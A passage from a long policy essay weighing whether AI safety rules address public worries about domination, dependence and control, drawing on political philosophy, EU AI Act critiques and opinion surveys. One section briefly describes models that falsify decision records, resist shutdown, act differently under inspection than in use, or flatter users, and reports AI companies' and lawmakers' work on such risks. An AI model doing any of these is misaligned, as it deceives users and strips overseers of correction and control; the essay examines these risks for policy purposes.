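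Even with a safe system, the benefits office can stop the claimant's income, so it has the capacity to interfere. Whether it can do so at will and with impunity depends on the rules that bind it and on whether she can take her case to someone who can overturn its decision. If she can, the office has power over her but doesn't dominate her, or at least not much. If she can't, it dominates her even while it pays her the right amount every month. Accuracy is not one of the conditions for domination. Greater accuracy makes her less likely to lose money by mistake, but it doesn't affect who may change the criteria next month or whether they must listen to her first.

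Domination can also change what people do even when no one interferes with them. Hamilton gives the example of a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements won't give away the surprise. A claimant might turn down a weekend's work because she doesn't know how the system treats irregular earnings. No one told her to refuse it, and the system might have handled the earnings correctly.

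Dependence makes this worse because, according to *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), which analyses the moral failures of AI systems, relying on these systems to mediate relationships leaves people vulnerable to domination. For example, a claimant with six months' savings can risk a dispute with the office that a claimant with no food at home can't. Hamilton argues that countries become vulnerable in the same way, because technology companies work across borders and change their products faster than governments can hold them to account.

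Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, considers an extreme case in which engineers build a superintelligent AI, far more capable than any human, and make it care about human welfare. Many people who worry about such machines would consider the safety problem solved. Sparrow thinks humans would still be in the position of pets, and "the pets of kind owners are still pets". To avoid this, the AI would have to be unable to act against people's interests, not just unwilling, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence.

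Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that domination by a friendly super-AI might not be so bad. In Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI*, a plain-language account of the paper, Luck says that the loss of freedom need not make such a future bad if the right kind of agent causes it. Such an agent would give people as much freedom as it could while keeping the ability to step in for good reasons. This argument may work for a nearly godlike being, but it is much less applicable to a city office or a software company, because nobody would want to rely that much on its benevolence.

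A more practical objection is that automation could reduce domination. Hamilton reports Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram's argument that an algorithm has no will to impose, removes officials' discretion in applying the rules, and makes decisions that don't vary with hunger or mood, as an official's can. A program that applies fixed criteria won't mislay a claimant's file out of dislike, as a caseworker could. I think one should grant this, at least for offices where officials abuse their power.

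But automation moves discretion to whoever sets the criteria, so Sparks and Jayaram attach a condition. A bank that uses an algorithm to grant loans, for instance, must be open to citizens' influence, so that customers can challenge the results. However good the algorithm is, the bank and its regulators determine whether that condition is met.

Some philosophers reject Pettit's starting point and hold that only interference takes away freedom. On their view, a claimant has lost very little freedom if the office handling her claim is very unlikely to treat her badly, and a safer system protects her freedom by making bad treatment rarer. No experiment can settle a dispute over what freedom is. Pettit's theory shows that a person could reasonably object to a system that has never harmed her, though someone who is content with a kindly master isn't making a factual mistake.

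### Trustworthy by whose judgement

The EU hopes that rules will make AI trustworthy and that people will then trust and use it. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, object that the law conflates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. They examined the Commission's 2021 proposal, which banned "unacceptable" risks, required the remaining risks of high-risk systems to be "acceptable", and left developers and technical experts to make most of the judgements about what was acceptable.

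Acceptability depends on who is judging. A supplier may find it acceptable that a system wrongly rejects one claim in a hundred, especially if officials wrongly rejected more. Claimants who would go without rent money might first want to know how quickly the office corrects its mistakes. Laux and colleagues also argue that trustworthiness has to be maintained over time, through checks, communication and accountability, and that it applies to institutions as well as technology. A certificate issued before the sale can't show how the office will behave two years later.

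Part of the critique is out of date. Laux and colleagues objected that the proposal defined no role for the people affected by a system's decisions, and the adopted Act gives those people the right to complain and to receive an explanation. But the provider still makes the first judgement about which remaining risks are acceptable.

It is also uncertain whether certification produces trust. In April 2022 Laux and colleagues searched for research on trust in public-sector AI and found 541 papers. Only nine empirical studies met all their criteria, and none of the empirical studies they had collected involved participants from the EU. Openness can even reduce trust. When Britain required annual reports to Parliament on animal experiments, the public seems to have become more suspicious of scientists.

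In *The trustification of AI*, Bareis points out that the EU's framework never defines trust, and finds its reasoning slightly circular because it treats AI as trustworthy on the grounds that the EU's own conformity system covers it. Mehmet Unver, in a chapter of *Technology and (Dis)Trust* (Bogucki, Fedorczyk and colleagues, 2025), warns of "displaced trust", in which compliance replaces a relationship between people and institutions. Unver distinguishes engineered trust, which audits and standards are meant to produce, from the trust people actually experience, and proposes narrowing the gap between them through citizens' panels and a role for civil society in writing standards.

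In a speech reported in the same volume, the legal scholar Michèle Finck called the Act "actually deregulatory" because common European rules restrict what member states can do on their own. If Finck is right, a law that certifies systems as trustworthy can also leave fewer institutions able to refuse them.

*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, which deals with digital health, reads the Act more generously, as an attempt to connect a person's decision to trust with the response of whoever receives that trust. A patient can't inspect a diagnostic system, but she can rely on a hospital and a manufacturer that have duties to live up to her trust. Laux and colleagues themselves say that nobody can create trust on command and that signalling trustworthiness is regulators' most promising option. Unver, too, calls the Act a necessary starting point.

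The trust critique therefore supports step 3 less strongly than Pettit's theory does. It shows that the label "trustworthy" doesn't establish that people have any control, but it doesn't show that they lack it. Nor would a rise in trust prove that they had gained control. An office with an excellent appeals process might still have very sceptical claimants, some of whom would use the process and keep it fair.

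### Safety of a component and safety of an office

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, rejects the assumption, made so far in this argument, that a model can be safe by itself. Dobbe works in *system safety*, an engineering discipline that has dealt with software-controlled systems for decades. Its practitioners treat safety as a property of the whole arrangement, including the software, its operators, their instructions, their management and the setting.

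Dobbe, following the engineer Nancy Leveson, argues that a component's reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. An accurate facial recognition system can reliably help someone persecute a minority. Weather models used in aviation are sometimes wrong, yet flights remain safe because crews get live measurements and train for sudden changes. Similarly, a benefits system that makes a few errors might do little harm if an official phones each claimant before stopping a payment, while a more accurate one could do a lot of harm if the office takes four months to hear an appeal.

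Dobbe was responding to the International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts, which defined the safety of an AI system largely as avoiding harmful outputs and focused on technical remedies. Dobbe concludes that product standards under the AI Act can never be enough by themselves. Dobbe calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron, because engineers can't work out what safety requires until they know what a system is for and where people will use it.

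*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from definitions. An international standard defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and society's values determine what is tolerable. Security means enforcing a policy that the system's owner wrote. AI companies' safety frameworks mostly check whether a model stays within limits the company chose, so in Singhal's view they make "the model secure, not the system safe". Singhal also notes that a flaw in one model simultaneously affects every organisation that uses it, whereas a hundred caseworkers make different mistakes.

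The problem with this reasoning is that it changes the meaning of step 3. If safety covers staffing, appeals and foreseeable hardship, then an office that leaves claimants stranded isn't safe, and "a safe system can leave people without control" starts to look like a contradiction. Step 3 would have to say instead that a safe component doesn't make an office safe. That is true, but a supporter of safety rules can accept it and ask for broader rules.

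There is also the practical objection that a regulator can test one product that 500 offices buy but would struggle to study 500 offices. Singhal accepts that limits on a model, such as restricting its access to dangerous tools, can reduce real-world risk. Certifying components is incomplete, but it is often the part that an inspector can do.

Even a broad definition of safety leaves open who decides what counts as a hazard. In *AI Safety*, Deepak P. (2024) imagines a job applicant whom an AI rejects for reasons that correlate with gender or race. If the system gives no reasons, she can't prove discrimination, and the employer may keep calling the system safe because the harm is invisible. Similarly, a well-run benefits office could prevent every hardship on its managers' list without giving claimants any say in what the list includes.

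### Dependence that designers build in

Companies often design systems to make people dependent on them, although the discussion so far has tended to treat dependence as something that happens after delivery. Hamilton describes social media and advertising algorithms that shape users' behaviour to benefit the companies behind them, without regard to users' well-being. In another speech reported by Bogucki and colleagues, the legal scholar Veena Dubal described how algorithms set gig workers' constantly changing pay. The volume's editors add that companies now deliberately design such systems to modify behaviour through fluctuating wages or targets.

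Training can produce similar behavior in chatbots. If developers reward a model for answers that users rate highly, and users like to hear that they are right, the model learns to flatter them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. A supplier of office software has more ordinary methods, such as storing records in a format that no competitor's software can read.

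These are design problems by the rough test used for the benefits office, since the supplier could fix them alone. Efforts to reduce dependence therefore need to address design as well as deployment. But the supplier may have little wish to fix these problems, because it profits from customers who can't leave.

People can still come to depend on a system because it is useful, even if it doesn't manipulate them or lock them in. For example, a blunt chatbot that lets people export everything they have written may be so helpful that they stop writing without it.

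### Controls that need a safe model

Every remedy for misuse relies on the model to some extent. An appeal fails if the model falsifies its record of why it rejected the claim, a suspension fails if the model resists shutdown, and an inspection fails if the model behaves differently in use than it did in the test.

AI companies and lawmakers take seriously the possibility that a model could undermine human control. Singhal cites OpenAI's framework, which includes research on whether a model could undermine its safeguards, and Google DeepMind's, which covers models that might interfere with operators' ability to direct or shut them down. Under California's law on frontier AI, some cases of a model deceiving its developer to get around controls count as critical safety incidents.

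This is a good reason to put model safety first, and it weakens the claim that regulators have their priorities backwards, but not the more modest claim that safety isn't enough. The frameworks Singhal describes protect the ability of developers and operators to direct a model. A perfectly obedient system gives the benefits office more control over the system without giving the claimant any more control over the office. If the person directing the system wants to persecute a minority, its obedience adds to the danger.

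Safety researchers can also object that they already count concentrated power as a risk, and it would be unfair to say that the field ignores it. Dobbe notes that the International AI Safety Report lists market concentration and single points of failure among its systemic risks. Deepak P. quotes the British government's warning, in the paper introducing its AI Safety Institute, that AI could "concentrate unaccountable power into the hands of a few".

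However, Deepak P. finds hardly any practical steps towards such goals in the official safety initiatives of 2023, and the International AI Safety Report's remedies were mainly technical. Testing, however thorough, cannot give a city a second supplier. If researchers extended safety work to competition, procurement and appeals, much of the disagreement would be about what the word "safety" means.

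### What is left of the distinction

Both the design and the deployment of an AI involve technical questions and questions of power. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) considers the people who *align* an AI by deciding which values and limits to build into it. They may coerce its users without giving any orders, because the AI restricts users for them. Whether this is coercion depends partly on background conditions, plausibly including whether users can go elsewhere. A chatbot's refusal to discuss a subject is a nuisance if there are ten other chatbots, but if the benefits office accepts applications only through that one, the developer's choice works almost like a law.

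The distinction is still useful for working out who can fix a problem. For each of the claimant's original complaints, the supplier can build something useful, but someone else has to make a decision before it helps her.

| Complaint | What the supplier can build | What someone else must decide |
|---|---|---|
| No human being to speak to | A way to hand a case to an official | The office employs officials to take the cases |
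| An appeal that reruns the same data | A record of reasons and a means to correct the data | The office or the law gives an independent person power to overturn the result |
| Nobody who can decide a claim by hand | A mode for practising on past claims | The office keeps enough staff and gives them time to practise |
| A supplier the office can't drop | Records in a format that competitors can read | The office negotiates an exit and pays to keep an alternative available |
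| No say over adoption | A trial version that claimants can examine | The city consults claimants before it buys and is prepared to accept a refusal |

Step 3 is therefore true of model safety but not of design in general, because design can make control much easier or harder to exercise. Most of the features in the middle column have little to do with whether a model is safe, so a supplier could pass every safety test without building them. An office could also buy all of them and leave them switched off.

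## Surveys: what people worry about and how they rate safety

Step 1 of the argument, that most public concern is about use, dependence and control, rests on evidence about public opinion. Theory can explain why someone might object to a benefits office whose AI system works well, but not how many people do. Much of the evidence comes from fixed-answer surveys, in which researchers write the possible answers and people tick or rate them. These surveys make it easy to compare thousands of people in several countries, but people can't tick a worry that isn't listed, and they may name different worries when they answer in their own words.

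Survey results depend heavily on the question. Europeans most often mention privacy and accuracy when asked what holds them back from using AI tools. Americans put human control and the protection of workers at the top when asked what their government should do about AI. But when people rate the requirements a particular system should meet, they put accuracy, robustness and safety first and human oversight last, which fits the argument poorly.

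### What holds Europeans back

The 2026 Special Eurobarometer on the Digital Decade, the EU's annual survey about digital policy, covered barriers to using generative AI (tools such as chatbots that produce text or images). According to the European Commission's *Children’s protection online is high priority for 92% of Europeans* (2026), 39% of people were worried about privacy and data protection, 36% about inaccurate or false information, and 32% about unethical use or misuse of the tools. These figures total more than 100%, so people could evidently give several answers.

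The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* (2026) also reports that 20% chose environmental impact, and other answers included job losses, biased design and not seeing a need. It puts privacy at 37%, which would make privacy and accuracy nearly tied. In Belgium, accuracy came first with 40%.

Accuracy is a matter of design. Misuse mostly concerns how people use a system, although built-in safeguards can make it harder. Privacy could be either. A chatbot that leaks conversations has a design fault, while an employer who reads staff conversations with a chatbot has made a decision about use. So concern about design and concern about use are at similar levels in this survey.

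The question also leaves out people like the benefits claimant. It covers only what stops people from using a tool themselves, and the claimant doesn't use the office's system. She might happily plan a holiday with a chatbot and still dread the letter about her income support. An office's power over applicants is hardly a "barrier to using AI", so even a very common fear of that power would barely show up in the answers.

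These concerns don't stop people from using AI either, and people can become more dependent on a tool whose accuracy they doubt. HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly* (2026) reports that 69% of existing users had increased their use over the past year.

### Dependence on foreign suppliers

The same Eurobarometer has the clearest survey result about dependence. The European Commission's *2026 State of the Digital Decade package* (2026), which dates the interviews to February and March, reports that 82% of Europeans favoured reducing dependence on non-EU suppliers and 85% supported investment in digital infrastructure developed in the EU. On the face of it, a large majority is worried about dependence on non-EU suppliers, which the AI Act leaves almost untouched.

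The 82% figure needs some caution because the questions covered digital technology in general, so someone thinking of cloud storage or payment systems would have agreed as readily as someone thinking of AI. Agreement was also high on nearly everything. 92% wanted children better protected online, and HTN reports that 89% thought it important to make digital tools more accessible, so 82% is ordinary for this survey. It shows that few Europeans like depending on foreign suppliers, but it is much weaker evidence of how strongly they mind.

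The Brussels Times reports that 58% of Europeans would be willing to switch to an EU-based provider at a slightly higher cost, mainly for greater security and reliability (50%) and better protection of personal data (49%). Those are largely qualities of the product. Someone who wants a European supplier because European software seems safer is worried about design, even though their answer counts towards a majority against dependence.

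Replacing an American supplier with a European one wouldn't necessarily help the benefits office, because the office might still be unable to leave the new supplier without months of unpaid claims. The survey measured concern about which countries control technology, but the argument about public services is mostly about whether an institution can get out of a contract.

### A question about safety that leaves out use

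The same survey asked people to choose between two statements about regulation, which The Brussels Times reports. Across the EU, 80% agreed that the development of AI "should be carefully regulated to ensure safety", even if developers face some constraints, while 15% agreed that it should go ahead with as few restrictions as possible, even if this means some safety risks.

This is good evidence that Europeans care about safety and would accept a burden on developers to get it, but poor evidence on whether they care more about safety than about use, because both statements are about development. Someone who mainly wanted to stop employers from monitoring staff would probably have chosen careful regulation as the statement closer to their view, and been counted as a supporter of safe development.

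Newspapers can also change the meaning of a survey result. The Brussels Times reports that 87% of Europeans see AI as a threat to democracy. According to the European Commission, the question was about the threat from online manipulation, with disinformation, foreign interference, AI-generated content and deepfakes as examples. Someone who feared only propaganda written by people could have agreed. The result does show widespread fear of deliberate misuse, and image generators become more useful to propagandists as they work better.

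### Human control and jobs in the United States

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was developing too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans. The poll was conducted by the AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The center questioned 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, drawing them from a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

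The poll also asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. According to *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Fortune, about eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Most people also gave high importance to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. About half did so for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China.

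The result about workers supports the argument best. The Associated Press interviewed Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who imagined self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. A truck that never crashed would threaten his job more than one that often did, so better design doesn't ease this worry and may well make it worse.

"Human control" is harder to interpret. One person might want engineers to be able to stop an AI that resists its instructions, a matter of model safety. Another might want a judge or caseworker, rather than a machine, to make certain decisions. A third might want the public to control AI instead of a handful of companies. All three could say that human control is extremely important, but only the second and third would have the concerns that the argument attributes to the public.

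Fortune's story leans towards the first meaning. It introduces the results with the risk that powerful models could evade control and hurt people, and Theusch mentioned the film *Terminator*. The story doesn't report what the other respondents had in mind, but some of the majority probably want safer models, so it would be a mistake to count them all as opponents of bad deployment.

The poll shows that many Americans doubt the institutions that would have to keep control of AI. Labow reports that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats to do better and 21% the Republicans. So most people who want the government to keep AI under human control probably have doubts about the politicians who would do it, and a better model wouldn't remove those doubts.

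Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) similarly reports that more adults expected AI to affect them and society negatively than positively. Majorities thought it was advancing too quickly and would put people's personal information at risk. The concern about speed is hard to classify because a person may think AI is moving too fast for engineers to test it, for workers to retrain, or for anyone to vote on it.

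In the nine-country survey reported by Social Europe, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI already harms society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. Men were more positive than women in all nine countries. Tibor Dessewffy, who wrote the article, suggests this may be because deepfakes and AI-fuelled harassment affect women most. If so, many women are worried about how other people use AI.

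### Worries about particular uses

The UK survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute described eight specific uses of AI, so respondents didn't have to imagine one, as they do when asked about "AI" in general. More people were concerned about AI that assesses eligibility for welfare than about facial recognition in policing. This order is surprising because the EU AI Act treats live facial recognition by police more strictly than AI in welfare offices.

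This survey also comes closest to listing mistakes alongside a concern about how people use AI, and both mistakes and overreliance were among the most common choices. The table compares it with the other surveys of worries and priorities.

| Survey | Question | Errors, bias and safety | Use, dependence and power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special Eurobarometer, early 2026 | What holds people back from generative AI | Accuracy 36%; bias also on the list | Misuse or ethical issues 32%; job losses also on the list |
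| Special Eurobarometer, early 2026 | What digital policy people support | Careful regulation for safety 80% | Less dependence on non-EU suppliers 82% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Which goals are highly important for government | Possibly part of "human control" | Human control and workers, each about 80% |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, published in 2025 | What people worry about in eight uses | Mistakes among the most common | Overreliance among the most common |

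Where a survey asked about both design and use, the results were close, so nothing in the table supports the claim that people worry about use *instead of* design. The strong version of step 1 says that "most" concern is about use, dependence and power, but the surveys don't show that these concerns are clearly more common than concerns about design. They do show that concerns about use, dependence and power are common enough for the conclusion to hold.

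### Almost the same risk for everything

Lima and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence against the argument. They surveyed 1,421 people in Germany, Spain, France and the United States, and analysed 1,413 responses. Participants read the AI Act's definitions of "AI system" and "risk" and had to pass a short test on them. Each person then judged four systems chosen at random from a list of 48.

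Twelve of the systems on the list, such as one that summarises books, would not have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. Another 26 were high-risk, including systems that evaluate job applicants or decide whether someone gets a government housing loan. The remaining ten, such as a system that infers employees' emotions at work, would be illegal. Participants rated the risk that each system posed to 13 rights and values, from 0 (no risk at all) through 3 (moderate) to 6 (extreme).

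Lima and colleagues found that people thought all 48 systems were moderately risky. If the public saw risk as the Act does, the researchers would have expected banned systems to score around 6, high-risk systems between 3 and 5, and the rest between 0 and 2. The average difference between the Act's levels was always less than one point. It was largest for freedom from coercion, where banned systems scored only 0.67 points above the least regulated ones. Overall, people thought data protection was the value most at risk (3.76) and the environment the least (2.57).

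This could support the argument, since people who object to the growing power of whoever runs AI might care little about the particular task. But there are more mundane explanations. Lima and colleagues point out that each description was a single abstract sentence, so participants may have pictured several different applications and answered cautiously. People may also know too little about AI to judge the difference. Each participant also had to give 52 risk ratings, which is a lot to do carefully.

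The descriptions also left out most of what the argument is about. They gave a system's purpose and sometimes its user, such as the police, but not whether the people affected could appeal, whether anyone had consulted them, or whether the organisation could manage without the system. Participants therefore could not react to a situation such as a benefits office with no caseworkers left.

### Regulation, but few bans

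For each system, participants also chose whether it should be banned, regulated in some way or left unregulated. The estimates by Lima and colleagues imply that about 9% wanted to ban the systems at the Act's lowest level, 14% the high-risk ones and 18% those that the Act bans. At all three levels, roughly nine in ten or more wanted either regulation or a ban. Two of the illegal systems drew more support for a ban than the rest, with about one in four people wanting to ban them. One altered a person's face in a political advertisement, and the other guessed people's political orientation from their appearance and behaviour to target such advertisements.

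This counts against the idea that the public wants to take decisions away from powerful users of AI. A ban is the only part of the Act that takes those decisions away completely, and fewer than one in five people wanted one, even for systems that lawmakers had judged intolerable. An employer reading workers' emotions is about as clear a case of a power imbalance as a survey could include.

The wording may have hidden some of the opposition. Several of the Act's bans apply only when a practice causes serious harm, but Lima and colleagues left such harm out of the descriptions because mentioning it might have pushed people towards a ban. For example, they represented the ban on exploiting vulnerable people with a system that infers income to show targeted political advertisements, which sounds much milder. "Regulated in some way" is also an easy choice for someone who has read one sentence,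 and it could include rules so strict that hardly anyone could use the system.

A less noticed part of the results is more favorable to the argument. It covers which perceived risks went together with wanting a system regulated or banned. People who saw a greater risk to legal limits on government, to equal treatment or to personal data were more likely to want regulation. Perceived risk to safety had no significant link with wanting regulation, but it did with wanting a ban.

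One extra point of perceived risk to legal limits on government raised support for regulation by only about one percentage point, other things being equal. Nearly everyone wanted regulation anyway, so there was little variation to explain. Still, these participants seem to have had more than product safety in mind when they asked for rules.

### Accuracy and safety first, oversight last

For the last of their four systems, participants rated how important it was for its regulation to include each of ten requirements. The scale again ran from 0 to 6, with 3 meaning "moderately important". Ensuring that the system "is accurate, robust, and safe" had the highest average rating, 4.58, and designing it to support human oversight had the lowest, 4.05. The other eight requirements included good training data, record-keeping and telling people when they are dealing with AI.

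The averages are precise enough that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and people in all four countries gave broadly similar ratings. They also rated the requirements about the same whether the system was illegal or only recommended films. So the public shares regulators' interest in accuracy and safety.

Surveys of 1,800 people in Germany and 1,756 in the United States measured support for four goals in adjusting how AI systems behave: accuracy and reliability, safety, reducing bias, and promoting a vision of how society ought to be. Accuracy and safety had the strongest support in both countries. Support for reducing bias was more cautious, especially in Germany. Americans supported all four goals more strongly than Germans did.

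The public repeatedly puts accuracy first in these results, which counts strongly against the claim that regulators have their priorities backwards. The results also make it harder to dismiss the AI Act's long list of provider duties as something only engineers care about. If a government could fund only one improvement to the benefits office's system, these ratings would support reducing wrongful rejections over improving the override button.

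Hardly anything on either list was about control over how AI is used, so these surveys don't show that people prefer accuracy to such control. Lima and colleagues included only the duties of providers and the Act's transparency rules, leaving out the duties of deployers and the fundamental rights impact assessment to avoid overwhelming participants. No item covered an appeal to a human, a right to refuse, a say over adoption or a way out of a contract. The four goals in the German and American surveys were also things that developers build into a system.

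The top-rated requirement also had an advantage because it combined three good things in one sentence, so a person who cared about any of them had a reason to rate it highly. "Support human oversight" named only one, in rather bureaucratic language. The gap in ratings was about half a point on a six-point range, so these differences in wording could matter.

### How people can want human control and rate oversight low

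Eight in ten Americans want the government to keep AI under human control. This is compatible with people in four countries, including the United States, putting human oversight at the bottom of a list, largely because the lowest-rated item isn't necessarily rated low.

An average of 4.05 is about one point above "moderately important". Oversight could finish last even if a large majority thought it very important. For example, if three quarters of participants gave it a 5 and the rest gave it a 1, its average would be exactly 4. AP-NORC counted people who chose one of its two strongest answers, while Lima and colleagues averaged everyone's scores, so the two methods can make the same opinions look quite different.

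Another difference is that AP-NORC asked about a goal for the government, while Lima and colleagues asked about a feature that a company should design into one particular system. The claimant wants an official who will listen to her, so she might think it extremely important that people stay in charge of benefits but care much less about whether the supplier has designed a good monitoring screen.

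It's also possible that people want control but doubt that oversight provides it. People who have dealt with a call-centre employee who couldn't change a computer's decision may not expect much from human oversight. Participants didn't explain their ratings, so we can't tell whether this is the reason.

Timing might also account for part of the difference. Lima and colleagues presented their study in April 2026, and the AP-NORC poll took place in late September. By October, according to Fortune, the idea of AI evading human control had become a more pressing concern, and even leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Americans may have been more worried about control by the time of the poll. Asking the same people both questions on the same day would settle much of this.

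### The public and specialists

Specialists answer differently from the public, at least when asked about society as a whole. The small European panel described by Ojanen and colleagues put concentration of power ahead of disinformation and algorithmic discrimination, which suggests that people who study technology policy share the argument's emphasis on power.

It is hard to say whether the public shares this concern, because the large surveys rarely include questions about it. Concentration of power is not among the goals that AP-NORC reported or the barriers that the Commission published. The study by Lima and colleagues comes closer, but its items on elections and legal limits on government concern the state and the political system rather than the size of technology companies. The lack of questions is not evidence that people care about the issue or that they don't.

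The comparison with lawmakers is clearer for individual systems. The Act distinguishes sharply between a film recommender and a system that identifies people's sexual orientation for advertisers, but the public rated them as almost equally risky. Lima and colleagues conclude that people may want basic rules for all AI, as European data-protection law has for all processing of personal data, with stricter measures where the risk is greater. They also think that better public knowledge of AI might help, which would mean that some of the disagreement is a mistake by the public rather than a fault in the law.

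### How the list of answers shapes the result

Poll results can depend heavily on which concerns researchers include. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports a Politico poll in which 29% of respondents named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% the risk of blackouts and 21% job losses. The worries about electricity are sensible because data centres use a great deal of power. But a reader who saw only this poll would think that Americans worry more about their electricity supply than their jobs, while a reader of the AP-NORC poll would rank protecting workers near the top.

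Two of the Politico answers were about electricity, with a combined 53%, and only one was about work. If the pollsters had split job losses into driving, office work and the arts, each would probably have received a smaller share, and employment would have looked like a minor issue. Worries about control could be understated in the same way, because "mistakes" is a single answer while control may be split into appeals, refusal, consultation and dependence on suppliers, if these are listed at all.

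Ratings avoid this problem because people can give a high score to as many items as they like, but a person who rates everything highly reveals no priorities. In the study by Lima and colleagues, all ten requirements fell within about half a point of each other. Accuracy came first, but the participants might not have given up much of anything else to get it. Ratings are more informative when people spread out their answers. In the AP-NORC poll, the difference between human control and promoting innovation was about 30 percentage points, which is hard to explain by a general habit of calling everything important.

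Survey questions that name a price give a better idea of what people would give up. In the Politico poll, 37% of respondents supported a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if it would add $5 to their monthly energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. The question that asked Europeans whether they would pay "slightly" more for a European provider gave no amount, so we don't know how many of the 58% who said yes would still agree if their bill went up by €5 a month.

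To test the argument about AI, a survey would have to state how many more errors people must accept in exchange for control. Dong and colleagues asked people to choose between welfare systems, but those choices traded accuracy against speed. A test of accuracy against control could offer a choice between a system that wrongly rejects two claimants in a hundred but lets an independent official overturn its decisions, and one that wrongly rejects one in a hundred but allows no appeal.

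## Interviews and open questions: worries in people's own words

Errors rank high in surveys of concerns about AI, but people mention them much less often when describing their worries in their own words. Americans write more about lost jobs, lost abilities and AI in the wrong hands, while students in Budapest describe robots at war with humanity. Very few people mention being able to appeal decisions or having a say in whether an office adopts AI.

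Researchers usually count open answers by *coding* them. They read a sample, draw up categories and assign each answer to one or more of them. Researchers do this after the answers come in, and a reader who sees only the totals can easily miss the choices they made, whereas anyone can inspect the list of options in a fixed-answer survey.

### Robots at war and robots that wash up

Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 30 undergraduates in Budapest between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and another 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. The students were 19 to 23 years old, and none studied science or engineering or worked in IT. The interviewers asked them to imagine a bad future and a good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately asked what they expected to happen.

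The students readily described bad futures, often drawn from films. Fifty of the 60 mentioned science fiction without prompting, and about a third used a title as shorthand. One described the distant future as "Like the Matrix!" Other themes included uprisings, machine dictatorships and people whom nobody needs any more. Eight students said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them brought it up.

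Students described good futures in much less detail. They mentioned better healthcare, a robot to do the washing-up and a house that obeys spoken commands. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of hopeful stories. They argue that without such stories, the politics of AI is mostly about preventing harm. One remedy they propose is a workshop in which people agree on a desirable future and work backwards to the steps that would lead there.

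Most students did not expect a war with robots. Only two thought science fiction was highly realistic, and students typically placed the darkest scenarios 100 to 200 years away. By the second round, many had used ChatGPT or similar tools, and the conversations focused more on misinformation, job losses and whether AI makes fair decisions.

Vicsek and Pinter do not compare worry about how AI is designed with worry about how people deploy it, and they never mention the AI Act. They mention dependence only in passing, as one of the issues that students thought dystopian stories raise. Vicsek and Pinter discuss power in their recommendations, where they warn that hopeful visions of AI must not become a way to justify existing inequalities or to whitewash technology companies' plans.

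If anything, the worst futures the students described count against the argument that people worry mainly about use and control. A robot that turns on its makers is an extreme failure of model safety, and a developer who could guarantee that the robot would obey would remove the danger. But the students were describing the worst thing they could imagine, which is different from saying what worries them.

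The study is more useful as a general warning that people answering open questions may name dangers they know from films, even when the researcher lists none. Vicsek and Pinter add that people may dismiss real concerns because they sound like film plots. A student who feared that officials would be unable to switch a system off might have kept quiet for that reason.

### People who stop doing things for themselves

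Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, published in September 2025, reports that 57% of American adults rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. Pew asked these people for the main reason in their own words:

- 27% wrote that AI erodes human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy or less creative.
- 18% wrote about its effect on accurate information.
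- 17% wrote about people's ability to control it.
- 11% wrote about crime and other malicious uses.

About 15% of all adults therefore gave the most common reason as their main one. It was also the most common reason among people who rated the *benefits* of AI as low, and about a third of them gave it. A schoolteacher in her forties wrote that children should develop curiosity and problem-solving skills "with our own human brains".

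This is a worry about dependence, and better design could make it worse, because a pupil has less reason to struggle with an essay when the chatbot writes a good one. Unlike the benefits office and its claimants, who are trapped, the pupil is not forced to use the chatbot, so a right of appeal or a second supplier would not help her. A developer could build a tutor that gives hints instead of answers, though pupils might get the answers elsewhere. The result is good evidence that making models safe would not remove a common worry, but much weaker evidence that people want more control over institutions.

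Pew's example of the second reason is the difficulty of telling what is real from what AI has made, which seems to be a different concern from accuracy. A more capable image generator makes this harder. A man in his thirties wrote that AI can create misinformation "a lot faster than people can".

Pew's "control" category is also broader than it sounds. To illustrate it, Pew quotes a man in his sixties who expected society to be "too slow to regulate and control AI". He was worried about lawmakers at least as much as about AI escaping human control.

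People can also resent a technology they rely on. The Irish Times' *‘More harmful than helpful’* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which roughly half of Americans born between 1997 and 2012 used generative AI at least weekly, while 31% said it made them angry, up from 22% a year earlier. Young people on three continents described a similar mix of dependence and frustration in interviews with the Financial Times. Misha, a 24-year-old interviewee with a master's degree in computing, said AI had made coding skills less valuable. This complaint differs from the schoolteacher's because Misha still has the skills.

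Journalists choose whom to quote, so the interviews don't show how common these feelings are, but they help explain how anger and regular use can both be widespread.

### AI that "takes control"

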